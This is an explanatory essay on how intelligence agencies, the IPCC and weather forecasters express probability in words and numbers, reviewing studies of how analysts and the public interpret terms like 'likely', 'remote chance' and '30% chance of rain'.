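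British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the information base (the sources behind the judgment), analytical rigour (how analysts examined that information), and complexity and volatility, such as how fast the situation is changing. An evaluation tool guides analysts through these factors, but the published guidance gives no formula for combining them. A short statement with the rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence.

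The American directive says that confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. It doesn't define confidence levels, but US national estimates have done so since 2005 in a text box that Marchio reproduces. "High" generally means high-quality information or an issue that allows a solid judgment, "moderate" means credible information without enough corroboration, and "low" means questionable or fragmentary information.

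The university's paper argues that these levels have never worked well. Agencies define them differently, and most reports seem to default to "moderate". The paper also points out that the same factors determine both confidence and likelihood. In its example of two invented countries, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence, but not that it will "almost certainly" invade, with low confidence, because an analyst who distrusts the evidence has no reason to be almost certain. Likelihood and confidence are therefore easiest to separate in the middle of the likelihood scale. Near the ends, low confidence makes sense only if the likelihood is based on something other than the doubtful evidence, such as how rare invasions are.

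Analysts also state confidence instead of likelihood. The 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a scale with fourteen likelihood terms, but Friedman and colleagues note that its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or less well supported.

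### One estimate in both systems

In a hypothetical case, an analyst estimates a 40% probability that an army will cross its neighbour's border by the end of June. Satellite photographs show troops near the border, but they may be on exercise. The only informant has no access to the president. Peace talks are under way and could collapse any day.

Under the American directive, 40% is "unlikely", so the analyst would write, "It is unlikely that the army will cross the border by the end of June." The analyst would then state confidence in a separate sentence: "We have low confidence in this judgment, because our only informant has no access to the president and the photographs are also consistent with an exercise." Under the directive, analysts should also name signs that would change the judgment, where appropriate, so the analyst might add that the arrival of field hospitals would make an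 attack more likely.

A British analyst would write, "There is a realistic possibility that the army will cross the border by the end of June." Comparing the invasion theory with the exercise theory makes the analysis more rigorous, but the confidence rating might well be low because the information base is weak and the talks make the situation volatile. Beside the rating, the analyst would explain that intercepted orders could raise it.

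The two reports express the same estimate, but people who took Kucharski's online quiz put "unlikely" at 19% on average and "realistic possibility" at 57%. Kent described part of this problem in 1964, writing that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but that calling it "improbable" sounds much more negative than the analyst intends.

### How well analysts keep to the scales

Analysts' own vocabulary is far larger than the official one. Dhami showed 26 British analysts eleven discs with different proportions shaded black and asked them to describe the chance that a spinner would stop on black. They used 145 distinct phrases. None of them used "realistic possibility" or "roughly even chance", and between them they used "possible" for chances from 10% to 60%. Dhami asked for their natural wording, so this doesn't show that they break the rules in their reports, but following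 those rules would mean changing much of their usual wording.

Analysts also read each other's reports, sometimes in a second language. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*. Each participant saw a chart linking twelve people to an insurgent group, with an English term such as "likely" on each link, and estimated the probability that each person was a member. For five of the seven British terms, the median estimate fell within the official range. The median for "realistic possibility" was 60%, above its range, and the median for "remote chance" was 30%, above its official maximum of 5%. The typical participant took "remote chance", the lowest term on the scale, to mean the same as "unlikely" and a higher probability than "highly unlikely".

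The participants didn't have the scale in front of them, although a reader of a real report might. But the British guidance says that the terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, and these two clearly don't. Dhami and colleagues recommend dropping "realistic possibility", which the Canadian intelligence manager Alan Barnes had already banned in his own unit. Allies add to the confusion by using different scales. NATO's "highly unlikely" centres on 5%, while Britain's centres on 15%.

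### How accurate the forecasts are

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Barnes and the psychologist David Mandel scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The unit's 15 analysts attached a numerical probability to most of their forecasts in internal drafts and removed it from the finished reports. Mandel and Barnes asked outside experts to determine what had happened in each case.

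The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which the predicted events happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination lowered that score by 0.182 and their imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016, which gives 0.074. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 ÷ 0.240). In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, forecasts by the best political experts explained about 20%.

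The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of it by moving forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, for example by replacing 75% with 90% and 25% with 10%. This cut the typical gap between forecasts and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and readers. They consider underconfidence less serious than overconfidence, and advise other agencies to study their own records before applying the same correction.

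The comparison with Tetlock's experts may flatter the analysts. The forecasts came from their own reports, so they had some freedom to avoid questions they couldn't answer. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were also too vague to score clearly, though including these raised the average Brier score only to 0.090. Another 16% of the unit's forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", and counting those as 50% gave a score of 0.097. In a larger follow-up, Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the likelihood words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. It is hard to say whether other countries' analysts do as well because most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in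 *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

### The dispute over numbers

British analysts use words so that readers won't think a judgment is more precise than it is, since most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. Analysts also worry that readers will separate a number from its caveats. When Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist, it overprinted them in red with an instruction not to use them without the full warnings. Barnes found that Canadian analysts also worried that managers could use numbers to check their performance.

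In the rounding test described earlier, Friedman and colleagues replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band, so Lowenthal's 60% and 70% both became 67.5%. The table shows how much this worsened the average Brier scores.

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Best forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands of Directive 203 | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
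| Two halves, as with "we assess" | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

Most forecasters therefore lose very little accuracy when their estimates are rounded to the directive's seven bands. The best forecasters, the top 2% each year, lose more because they can tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance, and both become "remote". Their percentage losses look large partly because their original errors were so small. A report loses much more information when it gives only a confidence level, as the 2017 assessment did, or only the words "we assess".

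Analysts who prefer words to numbers can't easily claim that precision is beyond them. In Friedman and colleagues' forecasting data, the ability to make fine distinctions had no clear link with education or numeracy after accounting for overall accuracy. It was higher among people who had received an hour's training in probability or worked in teams. But the forecasters were volunteers, and they answered precisely worded questions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Intelligence analysts must also judge longer-term prospects and current secrets, such as whether a country is building a bomb.

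The extra digits therefore carry information, which answers Lowenthal's objection. In the experiments with national security professionals described earlier, numbers made decision makers more cautious, which gives some reassurance that readers won't misuse them. Friedman and colleagues propose keeping the words and adding numbers to them. An analyst who thinks a single figure is too exact could give a range.

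Numbers also make it possible to score a report without guessing what its words meant. In 2010 ODNI set up a prediction market, in which intelligence staff forecast events by trading on them. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared its accuracy with that of ordinary reports by having people read the reports and infer a probability for each event. The market appeared more accurate. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that study, found that the inferred probabilities closely followed the readers' own opinions, so they may not have captured what the reports meant. The Canadian unit avoided this problem by recording its numbers internally. Its managers could use them to check the forecasts, but the ministers and officials who received the finished reports saw only the words.

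## Does publishing a scale make readers understand the words?

A published scale does little to help readers who have to look it up. They understand the terms better when the range is printed beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)", but even then many take the word to mean a probability outside that range.

Most of the evidence concerns the scale of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. It has seven terms.

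| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an author may use "likely" for any probability from 66% to 100%. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suspect that most people find this confusing. A reader would assume that "likely" means less than 90%, since otherwise the author would have written "very likely".

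### With and without the scale

Smithson and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 223 people from an experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. For each of 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, participants gave a best estimate of the probability and the lowest and highest values the report's authors could have meant. One group saw no scale, and another saw the official table and could reopen it at any time. Two more groups saw a range beside each probability word, either the official range or a narrower part of it.

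When the sentence contained no numbers, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the official range. Printing a range beside the word cut this to 41%. The table alone helped little. For the four main terms, a reader's lowest and highest values both fell within the official range 6% of the time without the table and 14% with it.

Without printed ranges, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With the ranges, the medians improved to 24% and 17%, but 17% is still well above the official limit of 10% for "very unlikely". Double negatives in some of the sentences probably made both terms harder for every group to understand.

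Later studies tested larger and more varied groups. In the 2012 experiment, a survey of Americans, the table did not help, but printed ranges did, whatever the readers' ideology or views on the environment. A 2014 survey by Budescu and three colleagues compared a separate table with printed ranges, using almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that printed ranges produced roughly twice as much agreement with the scale as a separate table did for "very unlikely" (32% versus 16%) and "very likely" (37% versus 19%). They helped less with "unlikely" (43% versus 37%) and "likely" (48% versus 38%). They also made the terms' meanings more similar across languages.

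Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar test on the US intelligence scale in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Their 924 participants, more than half of them Australian, read eight statements from American intelligence reports. One group saw no scale, one could click a link to the scale, one saw the range in brackets, and one could see the range by holding the mouse over the word. The table below shows how often best estimates fell within the official range in the three later studies. The 2012 figures are as Wintle and colleagues report them.

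| Study | Scale | No scale | Separate table | Range beside word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu, Por and Broomell | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| 24-country survey, 2014 | IPCC | Not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues | US intelligence | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The mouse-over version scored 65%, about the same as the table.

Picking numbers between 0% and 100% at random would land in the official range about 22% of the time for the four IPCC words and 20% for the four American ones. Readers of the climate sentences therefore did little better than chance unless the sentence included the range, while readers of the intelligence statements did far better even with no scale.

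One reason is that the American ranges are closer to ordinary usage. In the 2009 experiment, the median reader without printed numbers took "very likely" to mean 86%, which is within the American range of 80–95% but outside the IPCC's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because readers put "likely" at only 54% on average in the 2012 survey and at 73% in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. Participants in the Wintle experiment had signed up to hear about a research project and may have been unusually attentive. Sentences about climate may also bring out readers' own opinions.

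Wintle and colleagues' main measure was stricter than the one in the table. They divided the overlap between the reader's whole range and the official range by the total span of the two. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the scale gives 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, or 53%. On this measure, average agreement was 32% with no scale, 39% with the table, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with the range in brackets.

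Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, argued that this measure is too harsh. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% is within the American range of 55–80%, but scores only 40% because their range is narrower. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a measure that doesn't penalise narrower ranges. Agreement rose in every group, but printed ranges still had the same advantage. They concluded that this supports Wintle and colleagues' claim that intelligence agencies' current methods don't give writers and readers a shared meaning.

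### Why a separate table fails

Many readers never open the table. According to Wintle and colleagues, people in the 2014 survey clicked on the link only one time in eight. In their own experiment, 47% of those with a link used it at least once, and those people opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. About as many used the mouse-over, for an average of 4.5 statements. The mouse-over group also had instructions pointing out the feature, added after only 4 of 12 people in a pilot noticed it.

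Looking up the scale helped less than being shown the range. Overlap with the official ranges was 44% among people who opened the table at least once, compared with 66% among people who had the range in brackets. The people who opened the table may also have been more careful readers to begin with, in which case the 44% overstates how much the table helped.

A likely reason is that the words are so familiar. A reader who meets an unknown technical term knows to look it up, but may see no reason to look up "unlikely". Someone who has glanced at the official definition has to remember it in place of the meaning they have used for years.

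Readers also take the strongest terms to mean something milder than their official definitions. In all 25 samples of the 2014 survey, readers placed the IPCC's statements closer to 50% than the authors intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. This is partly arithmetic. If "very likely" means above 90%, answers can fall far below the range but not above it, so careless answers lower the average.

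The pull doesn't affect every word. Readers in Wintle and colleagues' study put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29%, both slightly further from 50% than the midpoints of the American ranges. This fits the idea that people keep a word's everyday meaning, whether it is higher or lower than the official one.

It is harder to explain why 60% of estimates in the 2014 survey missed a range printed in the sentence. Budescu told the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people may have let their own view of the climate influence their answers, although the instructions stressed that the survey wasn't asking for opinions. The IPCC's format for ranges may also be at fault. Wintle and colleagues cite a study by Harris and others in which readers' estimates stayed closer to the intended meaning when the range gave both ends, as in "0–33%" instead of "<33%".

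In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people who were better with numbers followed the American scale more closely, while education made no detectable difference. This is awkward because verbal scales are partly meant for people who find numbers difficult.

### A scale built from readers' usage

If readers won't adopt the official meanings, an organisation could define the words as readers already understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such a scale from the answers of about 340 Americans in the 2014 survey. Respondents had given a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate for what each word meant on its own, not in a sentence.

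The more successful of their two methods scores how well each probability fits a word. Suppose a reader's best estimate for "very unlikely" is 10%, but they say it could mean anything from 0 to 20%. For that reader, 10% scores 1, 15% scores 0.5 and 20% scores 0. Averaging all readers' scores gives a curve for each word, and the boundary between neighbouring words is where their curves cross. The other method uses only the best estimates and puts the boundary at the probability that readers gave equally often for both words.

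| Term | IPCC range | Range from readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues checked the new ranges against the British and Australian answers to the climate sentences. By their figures for each country, 50% of the British best estimates and 45% of the Australian ones fell within the new ranges, compared with 27% and 25% within the IPCC's. Their text gives a lower average of 43% for the new ranges, which is still a clear improvement. The new ranges are wider, but this explains little of the improvement, since random answers would fall within them 25% of the time and within the IPCC's 22% of the time.

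But the British and Australian readers had access to the IPCC's table and never saw the new scale. The comparison therefore shows which scale better describes how people already use the words. It doesn't show how well readers would understand the words if an organisation gave them the new scale.

The new scale also has a serious flaw for writers. "Likely" starts at 40%, so an author could use it for something that will probably not happen. This is partly because the four words together had to cover every probability, with no term for an even chance.

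Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts. They built a scale from the ratings of 34 Canadians and tested it on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' interpretations fell within the new ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for an older British one. Most of the advantage over the American scale came from the terms at the two ends. None of the British analysts' interpretations of "remote chance" fell within the American range of 1–5%, and only 12% of their interpretations of "almost certain" fell within 95–99%. Without those two terms, the American scale did as well as the new one, at 81% against 79%.

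The test may have been unfair to the American scale at those ends. The Canadian analysts rated only multiples of 10%, and the British analysts did a similar task, so few answers could have fallen between 1% and 5% or between 95% and 99%. Wintle and colleagues let 809 members of the public give any percentage, and found that their use of the seven American terms agreed fairly closely with the official ranges. But this study too found that people took "almost no chance" and "almost certainly" to mean less extreme probabilities than those on the scale.

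Organisations that assess rare events need a term for a 1% risk, but there may be no ordinary term that most readers take to mean a probability that low. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for extreme probabilities, but readers would again have to learn special meanings, so the number would have to appear beside the word.

In 2016, Budescu advised the IPCC to redraw its ranges to match ordinary usage, remove the overlaps and always print the range with the word. Authors with better evidence could print a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)". The 2009 experiment suggests that readers would notice the narrower range. Readers who saw the official range for "very likely" typically thought the authors could have meant values spanning 23 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who saw a narrower range.

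IPCC authors disagreed about the idea when Verma and colleagues asked them in 2014. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change because, he said, policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. But someone who misunderstands a familiar word without realizing it has no reason to object. *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood's later study of the IPCC's special reports, notes that the panel had not updated its framework for describing uncertainty since 2010.

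### What the experiments leave untested

All of these experiments asked readers what number the author meant. When the sentence includes the range, a reader can answer correctly by copying it, which shows only limited understanding. Readers who give the correct number may still misread the sentence in other ways. For example, Juanchich and colleagues found that "unlikely" can give the impression that scientists disagree.

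Readers also saw the scale in only one sitting. Someone who reads intelligence reports every morning might learn the official meanings over a year, especially with feedback, or might stop noticing the brackets. The closest evidence comes from writers. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in Alan Barnes's Canadian intelligence unit, where analysts put a score out of ten beside their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because they feared the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them. Barnes reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgments.

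The experiments used written sentences, which a reader can go back over. A patient listening to a doctor can't do that, and may remember only the word or only the number. But in conversation, the doctor can ask what the patient has understood.

The participants in these experiments also didn't have to act on what they read. In a study by Erev and Cohen, students chose basketball gambles about equally well with words and with numbers, so printing the range may improve people's decisions less than it improves their answers.

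## How do weather forecasters use percentages, and what does the public make of them?

American weather forecasters give the public the chance of rain as a percentage. Forecasters in Hartford and some other cities did this before the national weather service adopted the practice across the country in 1965 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). People who read "a 30% chance of rain" don't have to guess which number the forecaster had in mind, but many misunderstand what has a 30% chance of happening.

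### What the percentage refers to

The US National Weather Service defines the probability of precipitation as the chance that a measurable amount will fall at any point in the forecast area during a stated period. Its public guide, *Precipitation Probability*, sets the minimum at 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow, usually enough to form puddles, so a brief shower counts as much as a downpour.

The chance of rain in a forecast depends on the length of the period it covers. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked forecasts against weather records from across the United States. In those records, it rained in about 22% of 12-hour periods and 31% of 24-hour periods. Two websites can therefore give different chances of rain for Thursday and both be right, if one forecast covers 12 hours and the other covers 24.

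The percentage also refers to a single place. If a forecast gives a county a 40% chance of rain this afternoon, any one house in it has a 40% chance. The chance of rain somewhere in the county is at least that high and often much higher.

Many explanations of the percentage use the formula "confidence times area", including a TikTok video that Refinery29 (2021) examined. The forecaster multiplies the chance that rain will reach the area by the share of the area it would wet. The table applies two examples from the Weather Service's guide to an invented county with ten towns.

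| | Scattered showers | Widespread rain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that rain reaches the county | 80% | 40% |
| Towns that get wet if it does | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Published chance of rain | 40% | 40% |

On 100 days with the first forecast, showers would reach the county on 80 days and wet half of its ten towns each time, so an average town would get rain on 40 days. With the second forecast, all ten towns would get rain on the same 40 days.

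The formula gives the right answer for someone planning a picnic in one town. Schaefer and Livingston (1988) show why in *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?* If a gauge in each town recorded 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, the average of the ten readings would be the share of towns that got wet. The average of the ten towns' probabilities is therefore the share the forecaster expects to get wet, averaged over many such days, and not a prediction for any particular day. With the widespread rain in the example, either every town gets wet or none does, so the share on a given day is never 40%.

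The name "confidence" is misleading, because the first number in the formula is the likelihood of rain somewhere in the area, not how confident the forecaster is in the basis for that figure. Multiplying the two numbers also loses information that some people need. A crew that has to cover wet paintwork anywhere in the county faces an 80% chance of being called out in the first case and 40% in the second, but the published forecast is the same.

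A single figure for a large area can also hide differences within it. Schaefer and Livingston point out that three places with chances of 10%, 30% and 50% average 30%, the same as three places with 30% each.

Experts have disagreed about the definition too. Schaefer and Livingston quote a mathematician who asked colleagues in the 1960s what the Weather Bureau's percentages meant, and too often got the answer "nothing". *Through the Eyes of the Experts* (2014), a survey of more than 155 meteorologists and broadcasters, found that their definitions still varied.

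### Why the percentages are fairly reliable

By the 1970s there was good evidence that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature (Murphy and Winkler, 1977, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*). The usual explanation is that forecasters get exceptionally good training on the job. They make the same kind of prediction every day, and a rain gauge soon shows whether it rained. Their employers also routinely score the forecasts, often with the Brier score, and the Weather Service's Weather Prediction Center publishes monthly scores for its rain probabilities. An intelligence analyst, by contrast, may wait a year to learn whether a forecast came true, and may then have to argue about what the forecast meant.

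Feedback can't be the whole explanation, since the Canadian intelligence analysts described earlier were also well calibrated. But they were underconfident, which regular scoring could have shown them. In weather forecasting, software now makes some of the corrections. The National Weather Service (2026) describes a system that adjusts each computer model based on its recent record, then blends the results. The latest version, announced in NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026), greatly expanded the range of probabilities it produces.

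Some early forecasts were poorly calibrated, including the 85 that Brier published in 1950. Bickel and colleagues checked almost 13 million forecasts from three providers, made for 734 places between November 2008 and October 2010. The table compares the Weather Service's average forecast with how often it rained.

| Days ahead | October–March: forecast | October–March: rain | April–September: forecast | April–September: rain |
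|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 21.9% | 17.5% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 21.8% | 15.8% | 21.9% |

The forecast probabilities were somewhat low, especially three days ahead. This is probably partly because the Weather Service usually left out probabilities of 10% or less, and the researchers counted these blanks as zero.

Matching averages don't prove good calibration, because errors at high and low percentages can cancel out, so Bickel and colleagues checked each percentage separately. In the warmer months, the Weather Service's one-day forecasts of 10% and 90% passed their test, and 20% and 30% came very close. Rain was more common than predicted after forecasts of 40% to 80%, and adding five points to these would have improved them. The test was strict enough that a provider that had issued 10,000 independent forecasts of 50% would have failed if rain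 had followed 52% of them.

Commercial forecasts had stranger errors. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when the forecast was 80%. The company also avoided forecasting 50%, believing that viewers would take it to mean "we don't know". Yet it rained in only 22% of the periods the company forecast, so 50% would have been a strong warning. An earlier study, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), found that the company's forecasts overstated the chance of rain overall, particularly in the warmer months.

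Forecasters can also distort percentages to make them fit a category. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) examined official Australian thunderstorm forecasts. Meteorologists had raised many probabilities in the tropics to exactly 30% when the outlook category was "possible" and the chance of rain was above 34%. But they improved on the computer-generated forecasts between 30% and 60%, where the computer tended to overstate probabilities.

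Discrimination gets worse as forecasters look further ahead, but they can stay calibrated by giving the usual frequency of rain. In the cooler months, the Weather Service's Brier score was 47% better than that approach's for forecasts one day ahead and 33% better for three days ahead. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than forecasts that just gave the usual frequency, because its confident percentages didn't match how often it rained. Its human forecasters rarely changed the computer's figures for more than six days ahead.

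The third provider, CustomWeather, gave percentages in steps of one point. For the first few days ahead, rain was usually more likely after a forecast of, say, 43% than after one of 42%. Small differences between probabilities can therefore be informative, as they were for the best forecasters of world events.

### Mistaking the event

By the late 1970s, some meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages because surveys suggested that people misunderstood them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, suspected that the surveys had not distinguished between two mistakes. A person might misunderstand "30%" itself, or might understand the number but be wrong about which event it referred to.

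Seventy-nine people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, answered a questionnaire about rain forecasts. When asked which event a 30% forecast referred to, only 39% correctly chose rain at a particular point, while 56% chose rain somewhere in the area. They did much better on the meaning of the probability itself, with 90% answering one question correctly and 65% another. On the second question, a further 21% were wrong only in thinking that a 20% forecast meant rain on *exactly* two occasions in ten, rather than about two.

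When the forecast said "precipitation is likely today", only 28% identified the event correctly, compared with 39% when it gave a number. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that removing the number would help. Two-thirds of the participants also found a number more useful than the alternatives.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the result may depend on who answers. In earlier trials of the questionnaire with 236 people in four other places, 51% chose rain at a point and 43% chose rain in the area. Forty years later, the public seemed to have the same difficulty. Frame notes on a University of Reading blog that a 2020 survey by Fleischhut and colleagues also found confusion about the event being forecast rather than about probability.

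### The missing reference class

A percentage is always a percentage of some set of cases, called its **reference class**, but "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" doesn't name one. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the danger with a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. He meant 30–50% of patients, but many of them thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. When he started saying that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, his patients seemed less anxious.

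In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Participants could choose rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow, which the researchers counted as correct. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the correct answer, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. In all four European cities, people most often chose "30% of the time" and most often rated the "days" answer the least appropriate.

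When people explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. A young woman in Athens came closer to the official meaning: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

Familiarity helped only a little. New York had used rain percentages since 1965, Amsterdam since 1975, and mass media in Athens not at all, but correct answers didn't rise steadily with a city's exposure. People who had seen the percentages for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose "days". Official explanations may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather institute's website described a 30–70% chance as both "possible" and "in some places", mixing the likelihood of rain with how much of the country would get it.

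The official answer is open to dispute because it refers to days but not to a place. Schaefer and Livingston, who worked for the Weather Service, thought the expected share of the area was a more useful explanation than how often a weather pattern brings rain. By their account, someone who chose "30% of the region" was wrong about tomorrow but right about the average of many such forecasts. An Italian website that Gigerenzer and colleagues praise for warning against misreadings said that 70% meant seven chances in ten of rain "somewhere in this region", which is the answer Murphy and colleagues marked as wrong.

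Multiple-choice questions may also make people look more confused than they are. When Murphy and colleagues asked an open question, 58% of those who answered restated the probability, for example as "3 in 10". That may be enough to decide whether to take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what chance of rain people would take one. The average was 56% for those who chose "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". The differences were small, though in the expected direction, since the "time" and "region" readings imply that rain is certain.

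The New York result may not apply to the rest of the country. Morss and colleagues (2008) asked 1,330 people in the United States about a 60% chance of rain and gave them more answers to choose from. Only 19% chose "days like tomorrow", while 22% thought that 60% of forecasters expected rain. Another 9% didn't know, and 24% chose "other".

Misreading the percentage can matter when the chance of rain is low. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn says that many people take a 20% chance to mean rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time. In one of Joslyn's experiments, only 43% of students correctly answered "can't tell from this forecast", according to Live Science's *Rainy Weather Forecasts Misunderstood by Many*. The others were more likely to say they would wear a jacket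 or take an umbrella, which suggests they thought rain was certain.

In a second experiment, students were less likely to make the mistake when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. Someone who reads "20% chance of rain, 80% chance of no rain" can hardly think that it will definitely rain. The second figure doesn't show whether the forecast covers a point or a whole county, so it would not correct the error that Murphy and colleagues found.

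### Do percentages lead to better decisions?

People can misunderstand what a forecast means and still use it sensibly. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested this in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing or advice on whether to salt.

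A probability helps in deciding whether to salt a road because the right decision depends on costs as well as the weather. Suppose that salting costs $1,000 and an untreated icy road costs $6,000. Salting then pays whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. Even with a forecast low of 34°F, if there is a 30% chance that the temperature will fall below freezing, leaving the road untreated costs $1,800 on average, which is more than the cost of salting.

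Participants who saw probabilities trusted the forecast more and made better decisions overall, salting the roads more often when they should and less often when they didn't need to. When the forecasts became less accurate, those who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act on them. Probabilities reduced this effect, presumably because someone told there is a 30% chance of frost doesn't think the forecast was wrong if no frost comes.

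False alarms raise a similar problem, since people may ignore warnings that have proved wrong before. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, used the same road-salting task and varied how often advice to salt was followed by a night without frost. People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. A forecaster who almost never gives a false alarm will also fail to warn of many real dangers. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference, but adding a probability improved both decisions and willingness to follow the advice.

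These results are encouraging for percentages, with some limits. The task defined the event as freezing, so participants couldn't make the mistakes people make about rain. They also made many decisions and saw the outcomes, whereas a family may face an evacuation order once in a decade.

Official forecasters often express probabilities in words. Lenhardt and colleagues (2020), in *How Likely Is That Chance of Thunderstorms?*, studied the National Weather Service's Twitter posts and found that 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words. For rain, the agency has a scale that matches words to percentages. Its office in Birmingham, Alabama, lists "slight chance" for 20%, "chance" for 30–50% and "likely" for 60–70%. The scale has no qualifier for 80% or more, so a reader may take a forecast of "rain" as certain when there is still a one-in-five chance of staying dry.

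The same list pairs the percentages with words for coverage: "isolated" showers for a 20% chance and "scattered" showers for 30–50%. The pairing is convenient for forecasters, but it may encourage readers to think that the percentage measures how much of the area will get wet.

### The hurricane cone

The best-known way of showing uncertainty about hurricanes is the US National Hurricane Center's map, which has a white cone that starts at the storm and widens over the next five days. The cone joins a series of circles, one around each predicted position of the storm's centre. Each circle is just large enough to have contained two-thirds of the agency's forecast errors at that range over the previous five years. In recent Atlantic seasons, the radius has been about 40 nautical miles one day ahead and a little over 200 five days ahead.

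The middle of the storm has about a one-in-three chance of being outside the forecast circle at any given time. The circles that make up the cone are based on past errors, so they are the same size for every storm in a season, whether its path is easy or hard to predict. The cone also doesn't show how far the wind, rain and flooding will reach, so a town outside it can suffer badly even if the forecast is perfect.

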